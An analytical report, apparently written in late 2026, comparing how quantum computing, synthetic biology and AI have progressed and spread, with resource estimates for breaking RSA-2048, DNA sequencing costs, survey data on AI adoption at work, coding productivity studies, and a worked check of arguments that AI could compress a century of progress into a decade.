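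Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, have since cut the time to 2.7 days on Gidney's hardware model, still with under a million qubits. They roughly halved the number of Toffoli gates, the most resource-intensive logical operations, from 5.88 billion to 2.99 billion. But Gidney's settings took 3.1 days in their own benchmark, so the time fell by much less than the gate count. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) reduced the gate count further by using a language model to search for better circuits.

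Other recent estimates change the hardware as well. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) assumes more connections between qubits. Cain and colleagues use atoms that lasers can move around during a calculation. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, use superconducting circuits that suppress one of the two main types of error. Multiplying qubits by days gives a rough measure of the whole computation's size:

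| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time | Million qubit-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 6.7 |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | About 5 days | 5 |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | 1 month | 3 |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 102,000 | 97 days | 9.9 |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.1 days | 0.07 |
| Sharma and Lau, November 2026 | Under 1 million | 2.7 days | 2.7 |

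Gidney's twentyfold cut in qubits came mostly from running the machine for longer, since qubit-days fell by only about a quarter. The cut is still important because waiting five days is much easier than building another 19 million qubits. But this trade has limits, since Cain and colleagues' smallest designs for RSA-2048 use only 11,000 to 14,000 atoms but would take years. Elliptic-curve encryption is an easier target than RSA because its keys are shorter, and Cain and colleagues estimate that about 26,000 atoms could break a common version in ten days.

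The lowest figure in the table depends on the most optimistic assumptions about hardware. Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Alice & Bob, assume that a qubit can go about a hundred years without flipping between 0 and 1, far longer than anything measured so far. They estimate that the machine would need about 45,000 qubits if the flips came about once an hour. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly objects that Pinnacle's codes need ten connections per qubit and still lack efficient software for interpreting the error checks. Ivezic (2026) points out in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* that even Gidney's estimate assumes a grid with no defective qubits.

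Pappalardo and colleagues calculate that the qubit-days needed have fallen by five orders of magnitude in fifteen years. This is very fast progress, but it is in designs for a machine nobody has built, and it doesn't measure how quickly anyone can manufacture good qubits. Governments and companies still have good reason to move to quantum-safe encryption sooner, because the estimated size of the machine has shrunk.

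### Hardware and roadmaps in late 2026

Today's best processors have at most a few hundred physical qubits, according to Cain and colleagues. Quantum Brief's *Quantum roadmap tracker* lists larger machines, including a 1,121-qubit IBM chip and a 1,180-qubit array from Atom Computing, both from 2023, and a D-Wave machine with more than 4,400 qubits. But D-Wave's machine is a specialised device that can't run Shor's algorithm, and a large array is of little use if its error rates are too high for long calculations. Physicists have also trapped 6,100 atoms in a single array but have not yet computed with them.

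Error rates have improved a lot. On Google's 105-qubit Willow chip in 2024, errors fell as the error-correcting code grew, so the hardware was below the threshold. Tech Times' *Atom Computing Runs First Multi-Round Error Correction on Neutral-Atom Quantum Chip* (2026) describes a similar result with atoms. Vicinanza (2026), in *Why this 98-qubit quantum computer is a big deal*, covers Helios, a Quantinuum machine that holds 98 charged atoms in electric fields. Hughes (2026) reported in November, in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, that Helios had reached a failure rate of 0.0005 percent. If that were the rate for each logical operation, a run of 3 billion operations would still have about 15,000 failures.

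Counts of logical qubits can mislead too. The company Infleqtion ran 30 of them on 80 atoms, but Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, notes that the company's code has a distance of 2. Such a code can detect an error but not locate it, so operators usually discard the run and start again. This works for short calculations, but almost every run of a long one would contain an error.

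IBM has the most detailed plan for a much larger machine. IBM (2026) has committed more than $10 billion to quantum computing over five years and intends to finish a fault-tolerant machine called Starling in 2029. EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits* gives the design target as 100 million operations. Breaking RSA-2048 takes about seven times as many logical qubits as Starling would have and, by Pappalardo and colleagues' count, about 760 million Toffoli gates in each of roughly ten runs. Starling would be close to the size needed for a smaller test they propose, which takes 208 logical qubits and about 5 million Toffoli gates per run. Ordinary computers can already solve the problem used in that test, so it would show that the machine works but would not threaten any encryption that is still secure.

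Quantum Brief tracks 50 milestones at 21 companies and counts 27 as delivered, 2 as slipped and 21 as still to come. The resulting 93 percent success rate among settled milestones overstates how reliably companies meet their forecasts, because several "delivered" entries, including Willow, first appear on the date the company announced the result and so were never forecasts. Two of Google's most important goals, including a machine with a million physical qubits, have no date, so they can't be counted as slipped.

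Companies can also change a plan while keeping its main target. Holwerda (2026), in *IBM to offer access to a dual-processor quantum system in 2027*, quotes an Ars Technica report that IBM has cut the number of processors it plans to link from nine to two. Each will be larger, so the total number of qubits stays the same, and IBM still plans to pass 1,000 in 2027. Linking processors is one of the harder problems in building a large machine, and the new plan involves less of it, though someone tracking IBM's milestones could reasonably count passing 1,000 qubits as a success.

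### Is quantum computing a general-purpose technology?

Even with better hardware, a quantum computer would be faster only at some problems. The known exponential speedups depend on structure in the problem, such as the repeating pattern that Shor's algorithm uses. An unsorted list has no such pattern, and the best possible quantum method, Grover's algorithm, gives only a quadratic speedup, searching a million items in roughly a thousand steps.

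A quadratic speedup can easily disappear in practice. If each quantum step takes 10,000 times as long as an ordinary one, searching N items takes a quantum computer as long as 10,000 × √N ordinary steps. An ordinary computer needs about N steps, so the quantum computer is faster only when N exceeds 100 million. Splitting the search among many ordinary processors raises that threshold.

A theorem from November 2026 makes the need for structure more precise. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had conjectured a property of polynomials that would limit quantum speedups on random inputs. Turturean (2026) proved it in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, with an AI system at the startup Physical Superintelligence. The theorem concerns the number of times an algorithm must look up parts of its input, called queries, to answer a yes-or-no question.

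If a quantum algorithm makes T queries, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the bits of the input. The proof shows that unless this polynomial is nearly constant, at least one bit has a substantial influence on its value. An ordinary computer can look up that bit, substitute its value and repeat until the remaining polynomial barely varies. It then knows roughly how likely the quantum algorithm is to answer yes. This works on all but a fraction δ of inputs, to within an error ε, and takes at most:

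(4T)⁸ / (ε¹⁴ × δ⁸) queries

The bound rules out exponential savings in queries on most random inputs, but it allows large polynomial savings. For T = 10, the numerator alone is about 6.6 trillion. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* that the bound doesn't extend to search problems, where the task is to find an object with some property. Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry had already found an exponential quantum advantage for one such problem, even with random inputs.

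Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, argues that the theorem rules out only a type of speedup that most researchers already doubted. He was replying to people who took it as the end of quantum computing's promise. The theorem does not affect Shor's algorithm or the simulation of physics and chemistry, which is probably the most valuable use of quantum computers.

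Quantum computing therefore looks more like a powerful scientific instrument than a general-purpose technology, because its uses are still too narrow. The comparison with early mainframes is limited, because mathematicians already knew by 1950 that an ordinary computer could in principle carry out any computation, so the main obstacles were price, speed and software. Even a cheap quantum computer would be no better than a laptop at most office work. Researchers may yet find fast quantum algorithms for more kinds of structured problem, but they have found fairly few in the three decades since Shor's algorithm.

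### Synthetic biology: from copying genes to designing genomes

In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues joined pieces of DNA from different sources and got bacteria to copy the result. This technique, recombinant DNA, alarmed some biologists enough that they met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on safety rules. By 1978 scientists had used it to make human insulin in bacteria, and American regulators approved the insulin for sale in 1982.

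Those bacteria had received only a few foreign genes. In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute assembled a whole bacterial genome of about 1.08 million letters from synthetic DNA and put it into a cell of a related species, which then grew and divided under the control of the new genome. The project took about 15 years and cost about $40 million. But the team had mostly copied a natural genome, adding a few marker sequences to identify it as theirs, and did not know how to design a new one.

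In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI models trained on DNA to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. This was an advance in design, but each genome had only about 5,400 letters, roughly 1/200 the length of the 2010 genome, and a virus relies on its host for most life functions. Better design tools and cheaper DNA could also make misuse easier, which is why many DNA suppliers screen their orders and customers.

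### Reading DNA became cheap faster than writing it

The US National Human Genome Research Institute has published estimates of what it costs to sequence, or read, a human genome:

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million | $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,700 | 5 months |
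| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,700 | $525 | 33 months |

The sudden fall in sequencing costs after 2007 came from machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. A forecaster who extended the 2007 to 2011 trend would have expected a genome to cost about a hundredth of a cent by May 2022. Over the whole period, the cost halved every 14 months on average, but it rarely fell at that rate for long.

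The cost of writing DNA has fallen much less than the cost of reading it. Making a gene to order cost very roughly $10 a letter around 2000 and less than 10 cents by the early 2020s. At 7 cents a letter, the DNA for a human genome would cost over $200 million before anyone assembled the pieces, while reading a genome costs a few hundred dollars. Engineers who design organisms need to both read and write DNA, and they also have to grow and test what they make. Cheaper sequencing does little to speed up those tests.

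### Products grew more slowly

Costs and milestones like these measure what a laboratory can do and for how much. How widely a technology spreads depends on whether people want the result and can get it at a price they will pay. The biotechnology analyst Rob Carlson estimated that products of genetic engineering earned American companies at least $324 billion in 2012, equal to about 2 percent of the country's output, and that this revenue had grown more than 10 percent a year over the previous decade. At 10 percent a year, revenue grows about 2.6-fold in ten years, whereas the cost of reading a genome fell about 9,000-fold over roughly the same decade.

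Engineered insulin succeeded partly because people need so little of it. Someone who injects 40 units a day uses about half a gram a year, so one kilogram supplies around 2,000 people for a year. Doctors already prescribed insulin from pigs and cattle, so the engineered version had an existing market. Even so, animal insulin remained on sale in the United States until the mid-2000s, more than twenty years after the engineered version arrived.

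A car can easily burn a thousand litres of fuel a year, and fuel's price per kilogram is thousands of times lower than insulin's. The Californian company Amyris engineered yeast that turned sugar into an oil that could replace diesel, but it couldn't make the oil cheaply enough in large tanks. In 2012 it abandoned its production forecasts and turned increasingly to cosmetics and expensive ingredients. It filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

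Amyris's scientists had also helped develop yeast that makes the main ingredient for artemisinin, a malaria drug that normally comes from a plant. Sanofi began commercial production in 2013 and planned to sell it without profit, at about $350 to $400 per kilogram. But farmers had planted so much of the crop that the natural version sold for less than $250. Sanofi couldn't compete at that price, so it made none in 2015 and then sold the factory.

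Investors made a similar mistake about the whole industry. Zymergen, which used robots and machine learning to engineer microbes, raised about $500 million when it listed its shares in April 2021. Less than four months later it admitted that its first product, a film for electronic displays, would bring in no revenue that year. Its rival Ginkgo Bioworks went public in 2021 at a valuation of about $15 billion and bought Zymergen the next year for a small fraction of Zymergen's former value. By the end of 2024, Ginkgo itself was worth well under $1 billion. Both companies could test far more designs than an ordinary laboratory, but they produced too few of the finished products that customers were paying for.

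Unlike these failures, some biological products have spread quickly. In 1996, American farmers first planted soybeans engineered to tolerate weedkiller. These soybeans spread faster than electricity did in American factories, from 17 percent of the country's soybean area in 1997 to 91 percent in 2007. Farmers already bought seed and owned the machinery to plant it, so they had to change very little. European farmers had access to much the same science but grew almost no engineered crops, mainly because of public opposition and strict rules.

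Design can take up a small part of the time needed to develop a vaccine, as Moderna's Covid vaccine shows. Moderna settled on the vaccine's genetic sequence in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, after the company had run trials and built up production. This speed was exceptional, and it relied on about thirty years of earlier research on messenger RNA and on governments that agreed to buy doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine would work.

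## Adoption and output data for AI

Researchers can follow the spread of AI quarter by quarter, which they can't yet do for fusion or quantum computing. Today's systems do only part of what general AI would do, but data on their use are the best available guide to how fast general AI might spread and how soon it might raise output.

### From trying AI to rebuilding work around it

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September. According to PPC Land, Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. We can't add these figures, because many people use both. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* describes an earlier poll in which 35 percent of registered American voters had used ChatGPT in the past week and 24 percent had used Gemini.

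The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts use of generative AI, at work or at home, at 62 percent in May 2026. Nearly 90 percent of users use it every week, but only a quarter use it every day.

Two surveys of American workers separately measure the stages of AI adoption at work. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask a national sample about generative AI each quarter, and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes the results in its database, FRED. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* shows that the share of employed adults who use generative AI for their job rose from 33 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 45 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the survey's figures for weekly use and hours. The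 polling company Gallup asks about AI of any kind, and Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports Gallup's results for the second quarter of 2026.

| What American workers reported in the second quarter of 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Use AI in their role | 52% of employees |
| Use generative AI for their job | 45% of employed adults |
| Used generative AI for work in the past week | 39% of employed adults |
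| Use AI at work a few times a week or more | 30% of employees |
| Use AI at work daily | 15% of employees |
| Strongly agree that AI has transformed how their organisation works | About 7% of employees |
| Time spent working with generative AI | 6.3% of work hours |
| Time saved by generative AI | 2.2% of work hours |

The 7 percent figure comes from multiplying two results. Kemp reports that 47 percent of employees say their organisation has introduced AI, and Gallup found that 14 percent of employees in such organisations strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done. The true share could well be higher, because "strongly agree" is a demanding standard and a fifth of employees don't know whether their organisation has introduced AI. Still, few workers seem to think their employer has rebuilt work around AI. The time saved averages about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week across all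 workers, including those who never use AI, based on people's own estimates.

Firms report less AI use than workers do. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites Census Bureau surveys in which the share of American employers using AI rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 10 percent in October 2025 and 24 percent in October 2026. Part of that rise comes from a change in the question. The Census Bureau used to ask whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services", and in November 2025 it began asking about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). The share was 17 percent when the new question was first asked, so up to 7 of the 14 points gained since October 2025 may reflect the wording.

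*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts AI adoption in late 2025 at 18 percent of firms and 41 percent of workers. Firm size explains much of this gap, since most firms are small and large firms are more likely to adopt AI. Weighting firms by employment raises the firm figure from 18 to 32 percent (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026). Some employees presumably also use chatbots without their managers' knowledge.

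### How deep the use goes

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did, and which of those they used AI for. They describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers use AI, but no single task has an adoption rate above 70 percent. People with nearly identical jobs therefore differ a lot in whether they use AI. Workers with more experience of AI use it for more of their tasks, which suggests that adoption will deepen as people learn, though those who started earlier may simply be more enthusiastic.

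AI companies can study use directly from their logs. Anthropic publishes an Economic Index based on how people use its Claude models. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) analysed a million conversations for the September 2025 edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. The share in which users handed over a whole task with little back-and-forth rose from 27 percent in late 2024 to 39 percent in August 2025. Among businesses that had connected Claude to their own software, 77 percent of use was this general kind of automation, compared with about half in the chat app. Use was very uneven between countries. Relative to what its working-age population would suggest, Singapore's use was 4.6 times as high and Nigeria's was 0.2 times as high, so AI seems to be repeating the pattern in which technologies reach poorer countries early but are little used there.

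Chat logs are a poor guide to which jobs AI is changing, however. Bick and colleagues point out that software classifying a chat usually doesn't know the user's occupation. It labels more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations as editing documents, a task listed for occupations that employ only 2.4 percent of workers. Many of those users were probably lawyers or analysts writing reports. Logs also leave out people who don't use AI.

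### AI on the same clock as electricity and computing

Esposito and Zhang, who both work at the AI company micro1, try to compare technologies fairly by dating the same three stages for each:

| Technology | Breakthrough | First usable product | Mass standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Edison's lamp and the Pearl Street station, 1879–82 | Power line from Niagara Falls, 1896 | No date given |
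| Computing | Microprocessor, 1971 | Apple II and two rivals, 1977 | IBM PC, 1981 |
| AI | AlexNet, an image-recognition program, 2012 | GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, 2019 | ChatGPT, 2022 |

They conclude that the time from breakthrough to product fell from fourteen years for electricity to about six for computing and AI, while the time from product to mass standard stayed at about four years. The second finding is based on only two cases, because they give no mass-standard date for electricity.

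Both findings also depend heavily on the choice of dates. Pearl Street sold electric light to paying customers in 1882, so it has a good claim to be a usable product. GPT-2 has a weaker one, because OpenAI released it as research and at first withheld the full version. The table compares their dates with others that seem at least as reasonable:

| Technology | Dates used | Breakthrough to product | Product to mass standard |
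|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Esposito and Zhang's | 14 years | – |
| Electricity | Edison's bulb (1879), Pearl Street (1882) | 3 years | – |
| Computing | Esposito and Zhang's | 6 years | 4 years |
| Computing | ENIAC, an early electronic computer (1945), first UNIVAC delivered (1951), IBM PC (1981) | 6 years | 30 years |
| AI | Esposito and Zhang's | 6 years | 4 years |
| AI | The "transformer" design behind language models (2017), paid access to GPT-3 (2020), ChatGPT (2022) | 3 years | 2 years |

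With the alternative dates, electricity went from breakthrough to product as quickly as AI did, and computing took thirty years to go from product to mass standard. The stage lengths are therefore weak evidence that new technologies now develop faster.

Esposito and Zhang's comparison of use at work is more robust. Computers reached 46 percent of American workers in 1993, 16 years after the first mass-market PCs, and generative AI reached 45 percent about seven years after GPT-2. Counting from the IBM PC and ChatGPT instead gives 12 years and three and a half years. By these measures, AI spread two to three and a half times as fast as computers, and counting from the first mainframes would make the difference larger.

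AI and the internet spread at more similar speeds. The internet reached 42 percent of workers about six years after it opened to commerce in 1995, so AI was no faster if we count from GPT-2. Appel and colleagues effectively count from ChatGPT, and write that AI took two years to reach adoption rates that took the internet around five. Both technologies mostly ran on equipment that people already owned, which helps explain why both spread faster than the PC.

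None of these comparisons accounts for how much people use each technology. An office worker who used a computer in 1993 might well have spent half the day on it, while AI now assists with 6.3 percent of work hours.

### More code, but fewer extra releases

Programmers adopted AI early and keep detailed records of their work, so they provide some of the best evidence on output. They usually submit code as a "pull request", a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it joins the main program.

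In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Pull requests also got larger, so developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

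This doubling includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change among developers whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent at April 2026 levels of use. Two stricter methods gave estimates of 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly different from zero, but these methods probably understate an effect that grows with use.

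Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer began using AI, and most of the gain came later, as use accumulated. The effect was 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 and 12 percent in older ones, though the effect in older ones could be due to chance. This resembles electrification, which most benefited factories designed around it.

Reviewers struggled to keep up. Each handled about twice as many pull requests, but the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent as automated review took over. Developers reversed changes no more often than before, which is reassuring, but counting reversals would miss problems that take years to appear. The company gave its staff unlimited AI tools, so He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

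Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further towards the customer, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, showed these gains:

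| Measure of output | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 17-fold |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Pull requests | About 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

Because the control group is from a year earlier, something besides AI could have changed in between, but adopting coding tools without AI did not produce similar gains.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by human bottlenecks. People still have to review, test and release what AI writes, and more code is a poor substitute for that work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which is very low. In a simplified version with one stage, where code and human work have equal weight, the formula is:

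output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and the work of reviewing and releasing it both start at 1, doubling the code alone raises output by 21 percent, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26 percent. Unlimited code would add almost nothing more. This limit holds only while people do the other half of the work, so AI that could also review and release software would remove it.

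More app releases may not mean more useful software. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 on most of the four large marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues checked, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of them. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people need time to find the good ones. The study excludes software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

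### National productivity and employment

American output per hour grew by 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has grown by 2.3 percent a year in the current business cycle, which began in late 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. That is faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous cycle but close to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947.

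AI may still have contributed to productivity growth. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* puts the time saved by generative AI at 1.62 percent of work hours in the first quarter of 2025 and 2.16 percent a year later. If workers turned all of the extra saving into output, it would have added about half a percentage point to productivity growth. That would be a large effect for such a young technology, since steam at its peak added 0.41 points a year to British growth. But workers may spend some of the time on other things, and an effect of this size is hard to see in the national figures. The first estimate of the latest annual growth rate, in the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was later revised up by 0.3 points.

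The employment studies that Esposito and Zhang review give mixed results:

- **Denmark:** Researchers using administrative records ruled out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent two years after adoption.
- **Young American workers:** Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed ones.
- **Job advertisements:** After ChatGPT's release, American postings for routine jobs fell by 13 percent, while postings for analytical, technical and creative jobs rose by 20 percent.
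- **New firms:** Two studies found that 10 to 20 percent more firms started up in industries where AI can help most.

Esposito and Zhang's analysis of 72 American industries finds no clear link between exposure to AI and job losses through early 2026. Their model suggests that the data could miss the effect of gradual improvements in AI. A sudden 50 percent improvement in AI's efficiency would immediately cut paid hours by 4.6 percent, which payroll data rule out. The same improvement spread over seven years would cut them by at most 0.23 percent, too little for the data to distinguish from no effect.

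### A delay or a smaller effect?

Much of the apparent gap between AI use and output comes from counting users instead of hours. Even if half of all workers use AI, saving 2.2 percent of work hours is too little to transform national productivity. Computer use in the 1980s was also too small in scale to do so.

It is uncertain how much output will rise as use deepens. If AI is following the usual path of a general-purpose technology, firms are still making the complementary investments it needs, and measured productivity could be missing some of the benefit, a pattern known as the productivity J-curve. The gains at He and colleagues' company fit this reading, since they grew with use and were larger in newer code. Gallup also found that 78 percent of employees whose managers strongly support AI use it frequently, compared with 44 percent of others, though managers may be most supportive where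 AI is already useful.

AI may instead mostly speed up tasks that were not holding output back. The app data fit this explanation better, as do the answers of frequent users in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026). They spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in collaboration or mental effort. The evidence for a delay is currently somewhat stronger, because several studies find that gains grow with experience, but it does not provide a reliable estimate of the size of the eventual effect.

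Software should provide an early test. If AI's effect on output is only delayed, releases by developers who adopted AI in 2025 should keep rising over the next two or three years as teams reorganise review and testing, and the apps they launched should gain users. If releases stay about 30 percent higher while developers write more and more code, the smaller effect becomes more likely. Researchers would have to follow the same developers over time, because new tools could otherwise raise the average without any reorganisation.

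New firms offer another test, because they can design their work around AI from the start. If older firms' habits are the main obstacle, new firms should produce noticeably more per worker than established competitors with the same tools.

National productivity data will take longer to answer the question. If the time saved rose from 2.2 to 5 percent of work hours over three years, and workers turned it all into output, productivity growth would be about one percentage point a year higher. That is similar to the computer-driven surge of the late 1990s and large enough to distinguish from data revisions. If time savings grew that much and productivity growth did not change for several years afterwards, it would be hard to keep attributing this to delay. Total employment is a much weaker test because firms could cut jobs or raise output without doing the other.

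## Whether AI could compress a century of progress into a decade

AI will not transform a civilisation in ten years by saving workers about an hour a week. People who expect a transformation that fast mostly expect it to come through research, since AI that could do a scientist's job could speed up every other technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that this could bring a century's worth of technical progress in a decade. They imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years, with the Manhattan Project starting in October 1926 and the first atomic bomb falling on Hiroshima three months later.

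### The argument for compressed progress

They start from the claim that AI research effort is growing far faster than human research effort. They measure AI's effort by the number of human researchers who could do the same work. When they wrote, the computing power for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would let companies run 25 times as many equally capable AI researchers each year as the year before. The human research workforce grows by about 4 percent a year, so AI's growth rate (2,400 percent) is 600 times as high.

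This matters little while AI does only a small part of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument therefore also depends on AI taking over nearly all the cognitive work that researchers do, which they think is likely within two decades. Once AI gets close to that point, its growth rate matters more than its starting point. If AI began with the equivalent of 100,000 expert researchers, it would match the world's human researchers, who number about ten million, in 17 months if it grew 25-fold a year, and in just under three years if it grew fivefold.

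Finally, more research effort has to produce more progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that returns diminish for two reasons. Researchers find the easier ideas first, so each further advance takes more effort ("fishing out"), and those working at the same time duplicate one another's work ("stepping on toes"). Allowing for both effects, they calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade to deliver a century of progress.

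They then estimate how much it would actually grow in the decade after AI matches human researchers:

| | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | No growth | 2-fold a year |
| Efficiency of AI software | 2.5-fold a year | 5-fold a year |
| Computing power for running models | 2-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year |
| AI research effort | 5-fold a year | 25-fold a year |
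| Total growth over the decade | About 10 million-fold | About 100 trillion-fold |

The aggressive case assumes a software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software and the better AI then improves it even faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse give such a loop roughly even odds, but the conservative case does not assume one and still far exceeds 600-fold.

### Reproducing the calculation

Their model comes from the economics of growth. In a standard version:

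growth rate of technology = constant × (research effort)^λ ÷ (level of technology)^β

The exponent β represents fishing out, and λ represents stepping on toes. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ is 0.5.

Suppose research effort has long grown at 4 percent a year and then grows M-fold over ten years, at a steady rate r = ln(M)/10. Solving the equation gives the amount of ordinary progress that fits into the decade:

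years of progress = ln(1 + (0.04/r) × (M^λ − 1)) ÷ (0.04 × λ)

For the conservative case, M is 10 million and r is 1.61. With λ at 1, the expression inside the logarithm is about 248,000. Its logarithm is 12.4, and dividing by 0.04 gives 310 years, which agrees with MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure of "over three hundred". β cancels because fishing out slows progress in an ordinary century by as much as in a compressed one.

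| Growth in research effort over the decade | Years of progress, λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600-fold | 91 | 45 | 22 |
| 1,000-fold | 102 | 51 | 24 |
| 10,000-fold | 152 | 83 | 33 |
| 10 million-fold | 310 | 219 | 86 |
| 100 trillion-fold | 696 | 586 | 369 |

Diminishing returns do little to weaken the argument. Even if λ is only 0.25, the conservative case produces 86 years of progress.

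The most important assumption is that thinking can replace the other things research needs, such as equipment, experiments and trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for these by raising the required growth in research effort from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. (They compare this with ten billion-fold growth in a conservative case. Their own growth rates give only ten million-fold, which is still a thousand times the requirement.) But a fixed allowance is only right if enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments.

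The formula that Demirer and colleagues used for software can show what happens otherwise. Suppose research effort combines cognitive and physical work with equal weights, and cognitive work grows 10 million-fold in a decade. λ is 1 throughout:

| How easily thinking replaces physical work | Growth in physical work | Years of progress in the decade |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly easily (elasticity of 1) | 4% a year | 131 |
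| With great difficulty (elasticity of 0.25) | 4% a year | 11 |
| With great difficulty (elasticity of 0.25) | Tenfold over the decade | 26 |

So the same large increase in AI thinking could produce more than a century of progress or almost no acceleration. The elasticity estimate of 0.25 is for turning code into software releases. Nobody has a good estimate for science as a whole, and the elasticity surely differs between fields.

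MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that, with so much thinking available, AI could design far better experiments, get more from existing data and replace some experiments with simulations. They also define overall progress as an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could supply a century's worth even if medicine stood still. This is true by their definition, but most people would not call it a century of progress if mathematics advanced spectacularly for a decade while medicine advanced at its ordinary pace.

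### The argument that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if models keep improving. They distinguish advances in methods, such as a better language model, from the applications companies build with those methods and from adoption, when people and organisations change what they do. Methods can improve within months, while applications and adoption take years or decades.

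Safety concerns slow adoption wherever mistakes are serious, and hospitals have good reason to move slowly. Epic, a company that makes hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but independent researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, so its predictions partly reflected what doctors already suspected.

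AI progress is also limited by how fast developers can learn from the real world. A program can master chess by playing millions of games against itself because a simulated game is as good as a real one, but developers of self-driving cars had to test them on real roads and could expand only as fast as they could without killing people. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, opened a fully driverless service to the public in 2020, in part of one metropolitan area. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many valuable tasks to resemble driving more than chess, because the knowledge they require is unwritten or comes only from trying things on people and organisations.

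Organisations then have to rearrange themselves around the new tool, a point Narayanan and Kapoor base on the history of the electric motor. They also doubt that AI research will speed up without limit, since researchers tend to crowd into whatever approach is popular.

Critics pointed to the very large number of people using ChatGPT. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that user counts are a poor measure of how deeply people use it. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, in September 2024. Almost a year later, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users were using such models on a given day. They also explained that a "normal" technology need not be trivial or predictable, since the effects of electricity and the internet were neither.

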